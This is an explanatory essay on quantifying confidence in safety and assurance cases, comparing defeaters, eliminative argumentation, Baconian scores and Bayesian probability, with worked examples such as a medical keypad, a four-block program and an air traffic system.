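# Quantifying confidence in assurance arguments with defeaters, eliminative argumentation and Bayesian networks

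## What an assurance argument is and what confidence in it means

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Developers write one for the people who must decide whether a reactor, an oil platform or an infusion pump may go into service, and who must therefore judge how far to believe it. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved" (quoted in Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025, *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*). Engineers agree on most of that definition, but they disagree about what "justified confidence" is and whether anyone can quantify it.

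### The parts of the argument

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, start from a small example. The top claim is that the system is safe. Two subclaims support it, one that the developers have eliminated hazard A and the other that they have eliminated hazard B. Two items of evidence, say a test report and a design review, support the subclaim about hazard A, and one item supports the subclaim about hazard B. Subclaims and evidence are both premises, because each supports a step of the argument.

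The diagram omits the inference rule. To get from "A and B are gone" to "the system is safe", a reader needs a rule such as "if all hazards are gone, a system is safe", which authors usually leave unstated. Stating it reveals a gap, because the rule covers *all* hazards and the subclaims cover only two. The argument therefore also needs the premise that A and B are the only hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call such a premise a side condition or sideclaim, and they want authors to state it and support it with its own evidence.

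Full-sized cases have the same parts, but many more of them. Graydon and Holloway (2016) write in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that a single argument might contain thousands of reasoning steps and citations of evidence.

### Where safety cases came from

Older safety laws prescribed remedies for specific hazards. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives the example of Hartley Colliery, where 204 miners suffocated in 1862 after the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft. British law then required at least two outlets for every seam. Such rules work well against the kinds of accidents that have already happened. In 1972, a British government committee under Lord Robens recommended making whoever creates a risk responsible for controlling it, with regulators setting goals instead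 of methods.

After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade. Rushby offers no comparison group for that figure, so it is weak evidence of how much safety cases contributed.

British nuclear engineers had been writing safety cases since the 1950s, but as narratives about a design, without an explicit argument. In the late 1970s they had to assess an American reactor design with computers in its shutdown system, and they found no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They therefore required an explicit argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals.

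By 2016, according to Graydon and Holloway, the users of safety cases included the oil and gas industry in the UK and Australia, British defence, carmakers and some makers of medical devices in the United States. Engineers who modify a system years later consult its safety case to learn why it was designed that way. The reader who matters most here is the assessor, who may be a customer, a regulator or a third party, and who uses the case to decide whether the system is safe enough.

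### Why true premises are not enough

Safety arguments are almost always defeasible, meaning that their premises give good reason to accept the conclusion but new information could overturn it. In a mathematical proof, by contrast, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Goodenough and colleagues write the general form of a defeasible argument as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are exceptions. The dots are part of the definition because nobody ever has the complete list of exceptions, just as nobody can be sure of having found every hazard.

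The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described this kind of reasoning in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his model, a person makes a claim and offers data to support it. The warrant explains why the data support the claim, and corresponds to the unstated inference rule in the hazard example. Toulmin held that a warrant often needs its own defence. His model also includes rebuttals, which are the circumstances in which the claim would fail, and a qualifier such as "presumably", which marks how firmly the speaker is entitled to assert the claim.

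Later writers call Toulmin's rebuttals defeaters. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which attack a conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which attack the inference that leads to it. Henry Prakken drew attention to undermining defeaters, which attack the premises. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate all three with an argument adapted from Toulmin, that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. The last column below applies the same scheme to hazards A and B.

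| Defeater | What it attacks | Harry | Hazards A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced his British citizenship. | The system injured an operator during trials. |
| Undercutting | The inference rule | Both parents were foreigners not legally settled in Bermuda. | There is a hazard C that nobody listed. |
| Undermining | The evidence or another premise | Harry was born in London. | The tests for hazard A ran on an older version of the software. |

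If Harry renounced his citizenship, he is not British. The undercutting defeater shows only that the argument fails, because birth in Bermuda to two unsettled foreign parents does not confer citizenship. Harry can still be British, since he may have lived in the UK long enough to apply for citizenship and obtain it. The undermining defeater also leaves the conclusion open, since plenty of people born in London are British. An assessor who finds an undercutting or undermining defeater has learned that the case gives no reason to believe the system is safe, but not that the system is dangerous.

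Bloomfield and Rushby also apply "undercutting" to inadequate evidence, so their term covers much of what Prakken calls "undermining".

Researchers also disagree about whether every step of a safety argument should be defeasible. Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence on the field is unfortunate. Toulmin had in mind subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where the parties may not even share premises, and Rushby objects that Toulmin's model gives up the separation of reasoning from subject matter that makes logic useful. Rushby proposes making every step from subclaims to claim deductive and confining uncertainty to the steps where evidence supports a claim. In the small example, this means adding the sideclaim that A and B are the only hazards. The conclusion then follows strictly from the premises, and an unlisted hazard C would make the sideclaim false instead of breaking the inference. The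 doubt is as large as before, but someone now has to support the sideclaim with evidence. Rushby calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible.

### Failure, truth and justification

In ordinary talk about safety, "confidence" can mean how reliable the system is, how likely a claim about it is to be true, or how good the grounds are for believing that claim. One of these can easily be high while another is low.

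Suppose a weather forecaster predicts rain on at most three of the next thirty days, and 19 in 20 of her past forecasts came true. Her prediction is a claim about the weather, that the rate will be at most one rainy day in ten. Her record suggests a probability of 0.95 that this claim is correct. A listener cannot judge from either figure how good the grounds are for relying on the 0.95. She may have made 2,000 forecasts or only 20, possibly all in the dry season. Even if her record is long, nobody has yet checked whether her instruments are working this month.

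In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that being 95% confident that a software system is free of critical faults means believing there is a 5% chance that it contains some, which is different from a 5% chance of an accident. As an illustration, if software with such faults failed on one flight in 10,000 and software without them never failed, the probability of failure on the next flight would be 0.05 × 0.0001, or five in a million.

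Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the gap between likely truth and justification with a program made of four blocks of code. They ask whether any block contains an "egregious" error, one that makes every execution of the faulty statement fail. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of such an error, the program is free of them with probability 0.999⁴, about 0.996, before anyone has run it. One successful test that passes through three of the blocks raises this to 0.999. The probability has barely changed, but the engineer, who had examined nothing before the test, now has direct grounds for trusting three blocks and knows which one is still unchecked.

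In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein distinguish justification for a claim, which the argument and its evidence provide, from justification for *belief* in the claim, which comes from finding defeaters and showing them to be false. They conclude that "confidence" refers to the second, and building a case this way is called eliminative argumentation. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) instead define confidence in a claim as the assessor's subjective probability that it is true. These are different quantities, so before its first test the four-block program can score 0.996 on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure and zero on Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's.

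Hafver and colleagues point out that a probability also doesn't show how an assessor arrived at it, and that a calculation combining probabilities doesn't preserve the strength of the knowledge behind them. They prefer to mark each claim true, false or uncertain, and to allow "true" or "false" only where the knowledge is strong or where somebody can reliably control the assumption. In their example, there was good evidence that a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs matched human experts on a set of test images. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect a structure in person than when they look at pictures of it. Nobody had settled that doubt, so the claim that the tool performs as well as an expert's inspection was marked uncertain. Hafver and colleagues had not yet tried the method on a real case. The method is also strict, since one uncertain premise can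 leave the top claim uncertain, and they would not accept an argument in that state.

### Probability inside the claim and outside it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways of using probability in an assurance case. Assessment is internal when the top claim itself contains a probability. For some nuclear systems, for example, the claim is that "the probability that the shutdown system fails when called upon is below one in 1,000". The subclaims and evidence then contain probabilities too, and an established theory, such as the theory of statistical testing, has to justify each step from one probability to the next. Assessment is external when the top claim contains no probability, as in "the system is correct", and the assessor judges from outside the argument how likely the claim is to be true.

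Goodenough and colleagues also accept the internal kind, despite their view of confidence. They say that anyone who wants to know how likely a system is to be safe can put the probability in the claim ("the system is safe with 99.99% probability") and then look for reasons to doubt it, as they would for any other claim.

This choice relates to an older distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the world, and epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty *about* the world. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with coin tosses. Someone who tosses a coin they know is fair 100 times cannot say exactly how many heads will come up, though it will usually be between 40 and 60. This uncertainty is aleatoric. Someone who tosses an unfamiliar coin faces the same randomness but also has epistemic uncertainty, because they do not know whether the coin is fair. Bloomfield and Rushby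 then show both kinds of uncertainty in an assurance case based on testing.

Suppose the shutdown system has handled 3,000 randomly chosen demands without a failure. A system that failed on one demand in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so luck is an unlikely explanation, and further tests without a failure would make it even less likely. Bloomfield and Rushby class this uncertainty, which depends on the amount of testing, as aleatoric. But the testers also relied on an oracle, their means of judging whether each outcome was correct. If the oracle passes wrong answers, another 30,000 demands would not reveal the errors. Doubt about the oracle is epistemic, and reducing it takes evidence about the oracle itself. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an assessor could treat the aleatoric uncertainty within the claim and the epistemic uncertainty from outside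 it.

The evidence needs careful wording for the same reason. "Passed 3,000 tests" is true of almost any system if failures along the way do not count, so Bloomfield and Rushby instead state that the successes were consecutive and that no other failures occurred.

### What an assessor wants the measure for

The most obvious use of a confidence figure is in deciding whether to release a system. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve techniques for quantifying confidence, eight of which were proposed as ways to judge whether a system is safe or secure enough to deploy. Very few proposers explained how to use the figure in that decision. Without that explanation, a result of 80% could mean far too little confidence to deploy the system, just enough, or plenty.

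When people express their confidence as numbers, they at least have to notice when they disagree. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials planning it interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They contrast this with the *Challenger* disaster, where managers relied on quantitative risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, while engineers had serious qualitative worries about how the O-rings would behave in the cold.

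A more modest use of confidence estimates is to direct effort, and rougher figures are enough for this. Goodenough and colleagues care mainly about the doubts that remain, because an assessor can go through them and decide which deserve more work. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby propose assigning deliberately exaggerated values to the subclaims of a half-finished case, such as 95% for high confidence and 5% for low, then varying them to see which affect the result most. Effort also has to match risk. Standards for aircraft and industrial software sort components into levels by how much harm a failure could do, and Bloomfield and Rushby want a numerical estimate partly so that developers can justify asking for less evidence at the lower levels.

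The remaining use, also listed by Bloomfield and Rushby, is to compare one argument with another. This requires more of the measure, because the figure has to mean the same thing in both arguments. Goodenough and colleagues rule out this comparison for their own measure, a count of eliminated doubts, because two sound arguments for the same claim may have different numbers of doubts to eliminate.

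## Building an eliminative argument from a list of doubts

Eliminative argumentation is based on the idea that a hypothesis gains support as people rule out the ways it could be wrong. This idea comes from Francis Bacon, by way of the twentieth-century philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Goodenough and colleagues conclude from it that a successful test is meaningless by itself and counts only when somebody can name the doubt it removes, which many engineers will find odd. Building an eliminative argument therefore begins with identifying the doubts.

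### From a claim to a justified stop

Their example is a keypad that an operator uses to enter settings on a medical device. The developers have to argue that the keypad's design will not cause wrong entries.

1. State a claim that is either true or false. Here the claim is that the developers have mitigated entry errors caused by keypad design.
2. Write down what would make the claim false. These are the rebutting defeaters, and each begins with the word "Unless". Goodenough and colleagues name three: the operator hits two keys at once, different operators read the markings differently, or one push registers twice (key "bounce").
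3. Write out the inference rule and ask when it would fail. The rule is that if the developers have dealt with every design error they identified, they have dealt with entry errors caused by the design. It fails if they missed a design error. That is an undercutting defeater, which also begins with "Unless".
4. Answer each rebutting defeater with evidence or with a more specific claim. Against the doubt about the markings, Goodenough and colleagues put the claim that the markings are unambiguous. This claim has rebutting defeaters of its own, since experts might find an ambiguity in the design, or operators might make errors because of one. The evidence against these is a design review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs that show no operator errors.
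5. Ask why the evidence might be wrong. These undermining defeaters begin with "But". The experts may have reviewed a design that is no longer current, and the logs may be inaccurate.
6. Ask whether the evidence would be enough even if it were right. Accurate logs without errors prove little if there were too few trials, if the operators were unlike the real ones, or if they worked in unusual conditions.
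7. End a branch when no credible doubt remains. Goodenough and colleagues mark the end with a shaded circle, a terminator. They place one under the claim that the design review followed accepted practice, which disposes of the doubt that the review was deficient.

The resulting diagram is called a confidence map. Claims appear in clear rectangles, inference rules in green rectangles and defeaters in red octagons. The map for the keypad markings still has two open defeaters, one about unusual operators and one about unusual conditions. A conventional version of the same case ended at the logs, and its readers would not have had to ask who the operators were.

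Goodenough and colleagues find it useful to list the defeaters of a claim before thinking about how to eliminate any of them. A reviewer can then add to the list or reword it before anyone has settled on an answer.

Evidence can also support a defeater. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes three ways developers can remove such counterevidence: fix the system, restrict the claim to exclude the failure, or show that the reported error was not an error. If none of these works, they may have to reopen a defeater they had marked as eliminated.

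Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, use a later version of the notation with more ways to end a branch. They write "OK" beside evidence they accept without further doubt and "Res" beside a defeater they accept as residual doubt. Other marks show that evidence is not yet available or that a branch is undeveloped. They also allow a claim to be broken down into subclaims. They say the original form of the method, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein described at length in their 2015 technical report *Eliminative Argumentation*, did not allow this.

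In this later version, an inference rule can state how much confidence a combination of evidence justifies, on a scale of unknown, low, moderate and high. One of their examples starts from the doubt that a sorting routine may have a defect. The developers have inspected the code and run unit tests, but they have no formal proof that the routine is correct. One rule allows only moderate confidence based on the inspection and tests, because neither can establish that there are no defects. A second rule raises the confidence level once a proof exists. The diagram also serves as a plan, because it records how much confidence the developers would gain from work they have yet to do.

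### The defeaters of a four-block program

The program with four blocks of code is a better exercise than the keypad because its argument is small enough to map completely. A basic block is a sequence of instructions with one entrance and one exit. The single test ran blocks 1, 2 and 4 successfully. The argument concerns only egregious errors, which show up on every execution. Goodenough and colleagues first argue from the test that no block contains an egregious error, then argue from this that the program contains none. The table lists every defeater they find.

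| Kind | Defeater | State after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Block 1 contains an egregious error. | Eliminated, because the block ran successfully |
| Rebutting | Block 2 contains an egregious error. | Eliminated, for the same reason |
| Rebutting | Block 3 contains an egregious error. | Open, because the test did not reach the block |
| Rebutting | Block 4 contains an egregious error. | Eliminated, because the block ran successfully |
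| Undermining | The oracle was wrong to count the test as a success. | Open until someone checks how the testers judge success |
| Undermining | The result belongs to another version of the program. | Open until someone checks how the developers track versions |
| Undermining | The test did not run the blocks that the testers think it ran. | Open until someone checks the monitoring |
| Undercutting, from the test to the blocks | Every block could run successfully and one could still contain an egregious error. | Eliminated, because it contradicts the definition of such an error |
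| Undercutting, from the blocks to the program | The program has a block that nobody identified. | Open until someone checks the list of blocks |

At one point Goodenough and colleagues suppose that the testers have dealt with two of the three undermining defeaters, but their finished diagrams leave all three open, and the table follows the diagrams. Eight of the nine defeaters bear on the claim about the blocks, and Goodenough and colleagues score that claim at four out of eight. The ninth bears only on the step from the blocks to the program.

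Checking the oracle may well do more for the argument than the obvious next step, a second test that runs block 3. The second test would close one row of the table and leave four open. If the oracle is faulty, the second test is worth as little as the first, and the three rows that the first test closed have to be reopened. Nothing in the program or the test report indicates that checking the oracle may be more useful.

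In this example, the definition of an egregious error makes the step from the test to the blocks a tautology, so a proof can eliminate the undercutting defeater completely. Goodenough gives a more typical case, in which developers run static analysis, which uses tools to check the code without executing it, and find no errors. They want to conclude that the system is acceptably reliable, meaning that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The result is open to four undermining defeaters: the tools may miss some errors, the developers may have used the tools wrongly, a person reviewing the tools' warnings may have dismissed a real error, or some of the code may have escaped analysis. Even a perfect result would not show that the system is acceptably reliable, because static analysis cannot find various timing errors, confusing interfaces or mistakes in the specification and requirements.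 No definition rules these problems out, so the developers need other evidence for each.

The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) extends the same treatment to formal proofs. A proof is about a model of the system, so a flawless proof can still leave doubts about whether it applies to what the developers built.

### Defeaters in a positive argument

In Assurance 2.0 the argument stays positive, running from the evidence up to the top claim. A reviewer with a doubt attaches a defeater to the claim, evidence or step in question, and someone must then investigate it. In the example with hazards A and B, a reviewer might write "there is a hazard C". If the investigators find such a hazard, they sustain the defeater, and the case's authors have to repair the argument, perhaps by adding a subclaim about hazard C. If the investigators show that there is no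 such hazard, they refute the defeater, and the authors keep the doubt and its refutation in the case so that the next assessor need not start again. A refutation is itself an argument, so another reviewer can attach a defeater to it, and the exchange can run to several levels.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the aim indefeasible confidence, meaning that the assessor must believe the top claim and also believe that nobody has overlooked a doubt that would overturn it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) therefore treat defeaters as a "negative" perspective on a case, alongside a "positive" one that includes probabilities. In eliminative argumentation, by contrast, the refuted doubts are the only support for the claim.

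Diemert and colleagues defend the eliminative form by arguing that conventional notations do not emphasise doubt, so readers are less likely to question the claims and evidence, and authors have nowhere to record the remaining risk. This is a fair objection to a diagram that contains only claims and evidence, but it has less force against Assurance 2.0, which has a separate place for doubts.

The positive form suits Rushby's wish for deductive steps, which a logician can check without knowing anything about the system. But refuting ten doubts about safety does not entail that the system is safe unless there are no others.

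Both forms need the same evidence here, though. A positive argument has to support the sideclaim that A and B are the only hazards, and an eliminative argument has to eliminate the undercutting defeater that there is a hazard nobody listed, which is the negation of that sideclaim. The forms differ in which question a writer faces first, and whether that makes people think harder is more a matter of psychology than logic.

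The eliminative form is harder to read because readers have to keep track of negatives. An author might support a claim by showing that a reason to doubt the evidence against a reason to doubt the claim is false. Goodenough and colleagues, who invented the form, make a mistake with the negatives once themselves. In explaining the keypad map, they write of reasons for "doubting that" a rule "is false" where they must mean doubting that it is true.

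In practice, the two approaches have become more similar. Diemert and colleagues allow ordinary subclaims in an eliminative argument, and the Assurance 2.0 software can represent a fully eliminative argument.

### What users report

BlackBerry QNX used eliminative induction for the 2018 certification of its operating system for safety-critical products. The company had previously prepared assurance cases for the same product in six different years between 2010 and 2016, each time drawing the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (a standard way of diagramming claims and evidence) and modelling it with a Bayesian network. All six satisfied the auditors. The company says eliminative induction "certainly appears to ensure that the Assurance Case is more honest", and it values being able to doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence.

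This testimony is useful because the company had years of experience with the alternative. But the company was judging its own work when it used the word "honest". An auditor's approval could not be used to compare the methods either, since the earlier cases had all been approved too.

Diemert and colleagues draw on their experience with a safety case that Raytheon Canada developed for an air traffic management system it delivered to Nav Canada, the country's air navigation service. Controllers give each aircraft a code that identifies it to radar. If two aircraft in the same airspace use the same code, the software can confuse them, for example by showing one aircraft's altitude as the other's. The claim in the published fragment is that codes stay unique, apart from overlaps too short to matter.

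One defeater is that an aircraft may arrive from neighbouring airspace with a code already in use. The argument against it is that the system detects the duplicate and resolves it in time. Software tests, simulations and an analysis of historical data support the claim about detection, but the simulations may not have covered a wide enough range of conditions. The simulation scripts are based on real operations, but there is no analysis showing that they cover the known hazardous scenarios. Without one, the paper's rule allows only low confidence on this point. The paper carries this low value up through the argument and concludes that the defeater about arriving aircraft cannot be dismissed with high confidence.

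The fragment shows how a gap in one piece of evidence can keep the argument from establishing a conclusion several levels higher, near the top. Diemert and colleagues wrote it as an illustration and left out other defeaters for brevity, so it cannot show whether the method found anything Raytheon's engineers would otherwise have missed.

The boldest claim for eliminative argumentation is that it counters confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Diemert and colleagues cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case had become a "tickbox" exercise.

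The Nimrod review is strong evidence that bias can ruin a conventional safety case. It is much weaker evidence that listing doubts solves the problem, because people who are sure that an aircraft is safe can tick off a list of doubts with the same bias. Diemert and colleagues partly concede this. They write that listing doubts is not enough to overcome the bias, because it only replaces the question of whether the subclaims fully support the claim with the question of whether all the doubts have been found.

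They do not measure the effect. One could do so by planting known flaws in a safety case, giving one group of engineers the positive version and another group the eliminative version, and counting the flaws each group finds. In 2012 Goodenough and colleagues wrote that much work remained to show that the framework was useful in practice, including finding out whether people can easily identify defeaters and whether the method scales to larger systems. Diemert (2026) writes in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* that knowledge is still limited even about how far practitioners have adopted the various methods of assessing confidence.

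### Lists that nobody can finish

The undercutting defeater "there is a doubt that nobody thought of" applies to every eliminative argument, and no evidence eliminates it permanently. Operators may use a system in ways its designers never imagined, and the environment may change, so Goodenough and colleagues hope only to find as many defeaters as is reasonable and practicable. They report that this disturbs most people when they first encounter the idea. They reply that a safety case is always open to revision when new information arrives, and that the method only makes this visible.

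The reply is correct, but an assessor still has to decide whether a particular list is good enough, and a terminator means only that its author could think of no further credible doubt. Diemert and colleagues recommend arguing separately that the list is complete. For example, engineers who have listed each way a component could fail can defend the list by describing their experience and the systematic method they followed. Some doubt will remain, and Diemert and colleagues would report it as a risk that comes with the component.

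Checklists help more with doubts about evidence than with doubts about claims. Goodenough observes that items of evidence of the same type share doubts about their validity, so the four ways static analysis can mislead also apply to the next project. But a new system can fail in a way nobody has seen before, which a checklist compiled from old systems will not include.

Outsiders can supply some of the missing doubts. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defeater Cards* that people have overlooked the use of defeaters to audit a safety case that somebody else has finished. An outside reviewer has less reason than the developers to assume that the system is safe, but may not know what the developers took for granted. Existing documentation gives little help, because developers tend to record their defeaters inconsistently or leave out the reasoning. Gohar and colleagues found that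 several defeaters in the literature were so general that they amounted to "Unless it doesn't work".

Researchers have also used language models to find more doubts. In 2024, four of the six people who wrote *Defeater Cards* published CoDefeater, a process for doing this. In the same year, a group that included Diemert and Joyce, who co-wrote the air traffic example, described their practical experience of using AI to generate defeaters for eliminative arguments. Language models have improved so much since then that results from 2024 are a poor guide to what a current model would find.

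Even a better model's output would be hard to judge. An evaluator can check whether the model finds the defeaters that experts have listed, but the experts' list is incomplete too, and a perfect score would only mean that the model had matched it. An evaluator can also ask experts whether the model's new suggestions are plausible. Good suggestions are useful and show that the old list was incomplete, but they do not show that the new one is complete. The model may also miss the same things as its users, because it was trained on what people have written. Gohar and colleagues cite bias from training data as a limit on such methods. They want developers to name the tools they used so that a reviewer can look for the gaps those tools are likely to leave.

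*Defeater Cards* itself is about documentation. Gohar and colleagues collected 46 papers on safety cases and related subjects, including the auditing of AI systems. Two of them coded the papers independently, and the group distilled 16 criteria for what a record of a defeater should contain. The criteria became a form with six questions, as follows:

- *What* part of the argument is in doubt, and how did the doubt come to light?
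- *Why* does it matter, and on what assumptions?
- *Who* raised it, and with what expertise?
- *When* does the problem arise?
- *Where* in the system does it arise?
- *How* will the developers detect or mitigate it, and what risk will remain?

The main example is a small drone that flies out of its operator's sight and must detect other aircraft. The safety case relies on combining radar, optical sensors and radio signals from other aircraft, on the theory that one sensor makes up for the weaknesses of another. The card records that the sensors sometimes disagree, and that the system then alternates between avoiding an object and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The card's rationale is that combining poorly calibrated sensors can increase errors instead of cancelling them out.

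The card puts the doubt and the remedy on one page, so a reader can compare them. The remedy is to limit the angle of the optical sensor so that it never points too close to the sun. That should help with glare, a listed trigger, but it does nothing about radar clutter, a listed cause, and it is unavailable on some airframes. The card rightly leaves the defeater open and records that the drone may still miss an approaching aircraft. A one-line defeater such as "Unless the sensors disagree" would have left out the triggers, the causes, the remedy and the remaining risk.

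Gohar and colleagues filled in a second card for a DNA circuit and released twelve more from seven systems. They chose the examples and wrote the cards themselves, and they leave user studies to future work, so it is too early to say whether other engineers will find the form worth their time. A card also describes a doubt that somebody has already had. The questions may prompt related doubts, and a published collection may remind another team of one it forgot, but neither lets a reviewer tell how many doubts are missing.

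They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers deliberately leave out or misclassify the awkward doubts and carefully resolve many minor ones so that the case looks robust. A neat stack of cards could make such a case more convincing. They suggest countering this with formal criteria for completeness, automatic searches of logs and records of past failures, and third-party assessment.

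## Counting eliminated doubts as a measure of confidence

After listing the doubts, or defeaters, an assessor can count how many have been eliminated. Goodenough and colleagues write the result as i|n, read "i out of n", where n is the number of defeaters identified so far and i is the number eliminated. They call this a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon. The score runs from 0|n, when no defeaters have been eliminated, to n|n, when no identified defeater remains, which they call total confidence.

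### Scoring the four-block program

In the four-block program, the single test eliminated three of the four rebutting defeaters, which gives 3|4. If the testers have also eliminated two of the three undermining defeaters, as Goodenough and colleagues at one point suppose, that gives 2|3. The one undercutting defeater, which concerns the step from the test to the blocks, has been eliminated, which gives 1|1. The total for the claim that no block contains an egregious error is then 6|8, or 4|8 if the testers have eliminated none of the undermining defeaters.

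Simplifying these scores like fractions loses information. A claim at 2|4 has four known reasons for doubt, two of which still stand. Reducing the score to 1|2 would imply that there are only two known reasons, one of which still stands. Writing 50% is worse, because it drops both counts and suggests an even chance that the claim is true, which nobody has estimated.

When an author refines a general doubt into more specific ones, only the specific ones count. The map for the keypad markings contains eight defeaters, but two of them are general doubts that the other six replace. The argument eliminates four of the six, so the claim that the markings are unambiguous scores 4|6.

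Goodenough and colleagues also propose, more tentatively, a way to combine the scores of subclaims into a score for the claim above them. An assessor pools the defeaters of all the subclaims, removes duplicates, and adds any defeaters that apply only to the higher claim. There is always at least one, because the step from the subclaims to the claim has its own undercutting defeater. In the program, this defeater is the possibility that nobody identified one of the blocks, and adding it changes the score from 4|8 for the blocks to 4|9 for the whole program.

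Suppose one subclaim scores i|m, another scores j|n, and the developers have eliminated k of the p defeaters that belong only to the higher claim. If the subclaims share no defeaters, the higher claim scores (i + j + k)|(m + n + p). If every defeater of one subclaim is also a defeater of the other, it scores (max(i, j) + k)|(max(m, n) + p). Goodenough and colleagues treat these two scores as the ends of a range. In the example with hazards A and B, suppose each subclaim scores 3|4 and the top claim has one open defeater of its own, that there is a third hazard. The range is then 3|5 to 6|9.

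If the two subclaims have the same three eliminated defeaters but different open ones, the top claim scores 3|6. Read as a fraction, this is lower than both ends of the range, 3|5 and 6|9. The scores are not meant to be read as fractions, but then it is unclear what it means for one score to lie between two others. The number of open doubts is easier to interpret. It is three at both 6|9 and 3|6, and two at 3|5.

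### Bacon's experiments and Cohen's ranks

Bacon was interested in what experiments can show. A hypothesis that has succeeded a hundred times under the same conditions has had fewer chances to fail than one that has succeeded under many different conditions. The philosopher Ian Hacking held that Bacon was not concerned with probability. Cohen (2002), in *Some Historical Remarks on the Baconian Conception of Probability*, called this an important mistake. He argued that Bacon and later writers, into the nineteenth century, reasoned about a kind of probability that does not follow the mathematics of chance. He named the mathematical kind "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal. Cohen worked out the theory of the non-mathematical kind himself and credited Bacon with only its beginnings.

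In Cohen's theory, the support for a hypothesis depends on how severe a test it has survived. The memoir *Laurence Jonathan Cohen* (Levi, 2008) describes the scale. The investigator first ranks the variables that could matter by importance. The mildest test is to look for counterexamples in normal conditions, and a hypothesis that survives it has support of grade 1/n. The next test also varies the most important variable, and surviving it raises the hypothesis's support to 2/n. Each later test varies one more variable along with the earlier ones.

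For a medical device, the variables might be supply voltage, vibration and temperature, in that order. A device that works in normal conditions has grade 1/4. If it still works when the engineers vary the voltage, it has 2/4, and if it also works under vibration, 3/4. If it then fails in the cold, it keeps its 3/4, and the engineers can still rely on it in the conditions that the earlier tests covered. Developers get much the same effect when they restrict a claim to exclude a known failure.

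Goodenough and colleagues define i/n as the number of doubts eliminated out of those identified, citing Cohen's 1970 book *The Implications of Induction*. On Levi's account of the same book, i/n is a rank. A device that has passed vibration and temperature tests but has not been tested at other voltages stays at 1/4, because the voltage test comes first. Counting would give it two eliminated doubts out of three.

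Ranks also cannot be added, because the step from 1/4 to 2/4 need not be as large as the step from 3/4 to 4/4. In *Some Historical Remarks*, Cohen writes that the classical Baconians, except John Stuart Mill, were right not to assume that the values of evidence are additive. Goodenough and colleagues pool lists of defeaters rather than adding ranks. Their totals are correct counts of defeaters, but they are no longer grades on Cohen's scale.

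### The same claims with probabilities attached

Suppose that 95 of the last 100 infusion pumps from one manufacturer had no dangerous software faults. An assessor who knows nothing else about the next pump might assign a probability of 0.95 that it has none either. Its Baconian score is still 0|n, because nobody has examined the pump to eliminate any of the n doubts about it.

*The Probable and the Provable* (Cohen, 1977) gives a legal example with the same structure. Of 1,000 people watching a rodeo, only 499 paid to get in. There were no tickets, and no witness can say whether a particular spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501. If courts decided civil cases on the balance of mathematical probability, the organisers could apparently win the admission money from A without any evidence specifically about A. The same reasoning would work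 against every other spectator, including the 499 who paid.

A Bayesian confidence of zero means the assessor is certain the claim is false, so the opposite claim has a probability of one, whereas a Baconian score of zero means only that the claim has no support so far, and the opposite claim may have none either. The table gives all three measures for the pump and, in the last row, for a pair of independent subclaims.

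| Case | Cohen's rank | Count of doubts | Bayesian confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump has no dangerous fault (nobody has examined it) | 0 | 0 out of n | 0.95 |
| The pump has a dangerous fault (nobody has examined it) | 0 | 0 out of the doubts about this claim | 0.05 |
| Two subclaims are both true | The lower of the two ranks: 3/4 and 2/4 give 2/4 | The pooled list: 3 out of 4 and 2 out of 4 give 5 out of 8, if they share no doubts | The product: 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72 |

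Cohen argued that the multiplication rule does not fit legal proof in the Anglo-American system. A plaintiff who must prove two independent points, and proves each to a probability of 0.7, would have only 0.49 for the whole case and would lose. Cohen's rule also handles a lottery puzzle that Levi traces to Henry Kyburg. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Anyone who accepts every claim with a probability that high must accept that each ticket will lose, and therefore that no ticket will win, which is false. On Cohen's scale, "this ticket will win" and "this ticket will lose" both have a probability of zero, so nobody has to accept either.

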